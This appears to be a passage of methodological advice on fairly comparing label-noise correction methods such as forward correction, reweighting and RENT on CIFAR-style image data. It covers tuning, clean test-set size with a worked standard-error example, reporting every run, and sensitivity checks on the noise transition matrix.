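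Each method needs its own learning rate, chosen with the same number of attempts. Both should use the same stopping rule, such as stopping at the lowest forward loss on held-out noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues kept their 1,000 clean tuning images out of every method's training data and used subsets of 250 and 500 to test whether fewer images would lead to the same choices.

The final test needs a separate set of clean images, and 1,000 may be too few. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, only forward correction is right on 35 and only reweighting is right on 25. Their accuracies differ by one percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. With 5,000 images and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.35 points, which is small enough to detect the difference. Noisy test labels are a poor substitute because interpreting them depends on the same transition matrix, which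 may be wrong.

The comparison should also include an uncorrected network, since most corrections made little difference on the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N. RENT is worth including because it takes only a few extra lines of code. The results should give the clean loss as well as the accuracy, and they should list every run, because a mean of 12% over two working runs and three collapsed ones doesn't describe any of them. If a run collapses, it is best to look for a numerical fault before judging the method.

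The last step is to repeat the comparison with other plausible matrices. If an audit puts the share of cats labelled dog between 24% and 36%, one can train with both methods at 24% and again at 36%. If one method's lead disappears at either value, that lead depends too much on the matrix to justify choosing the method.
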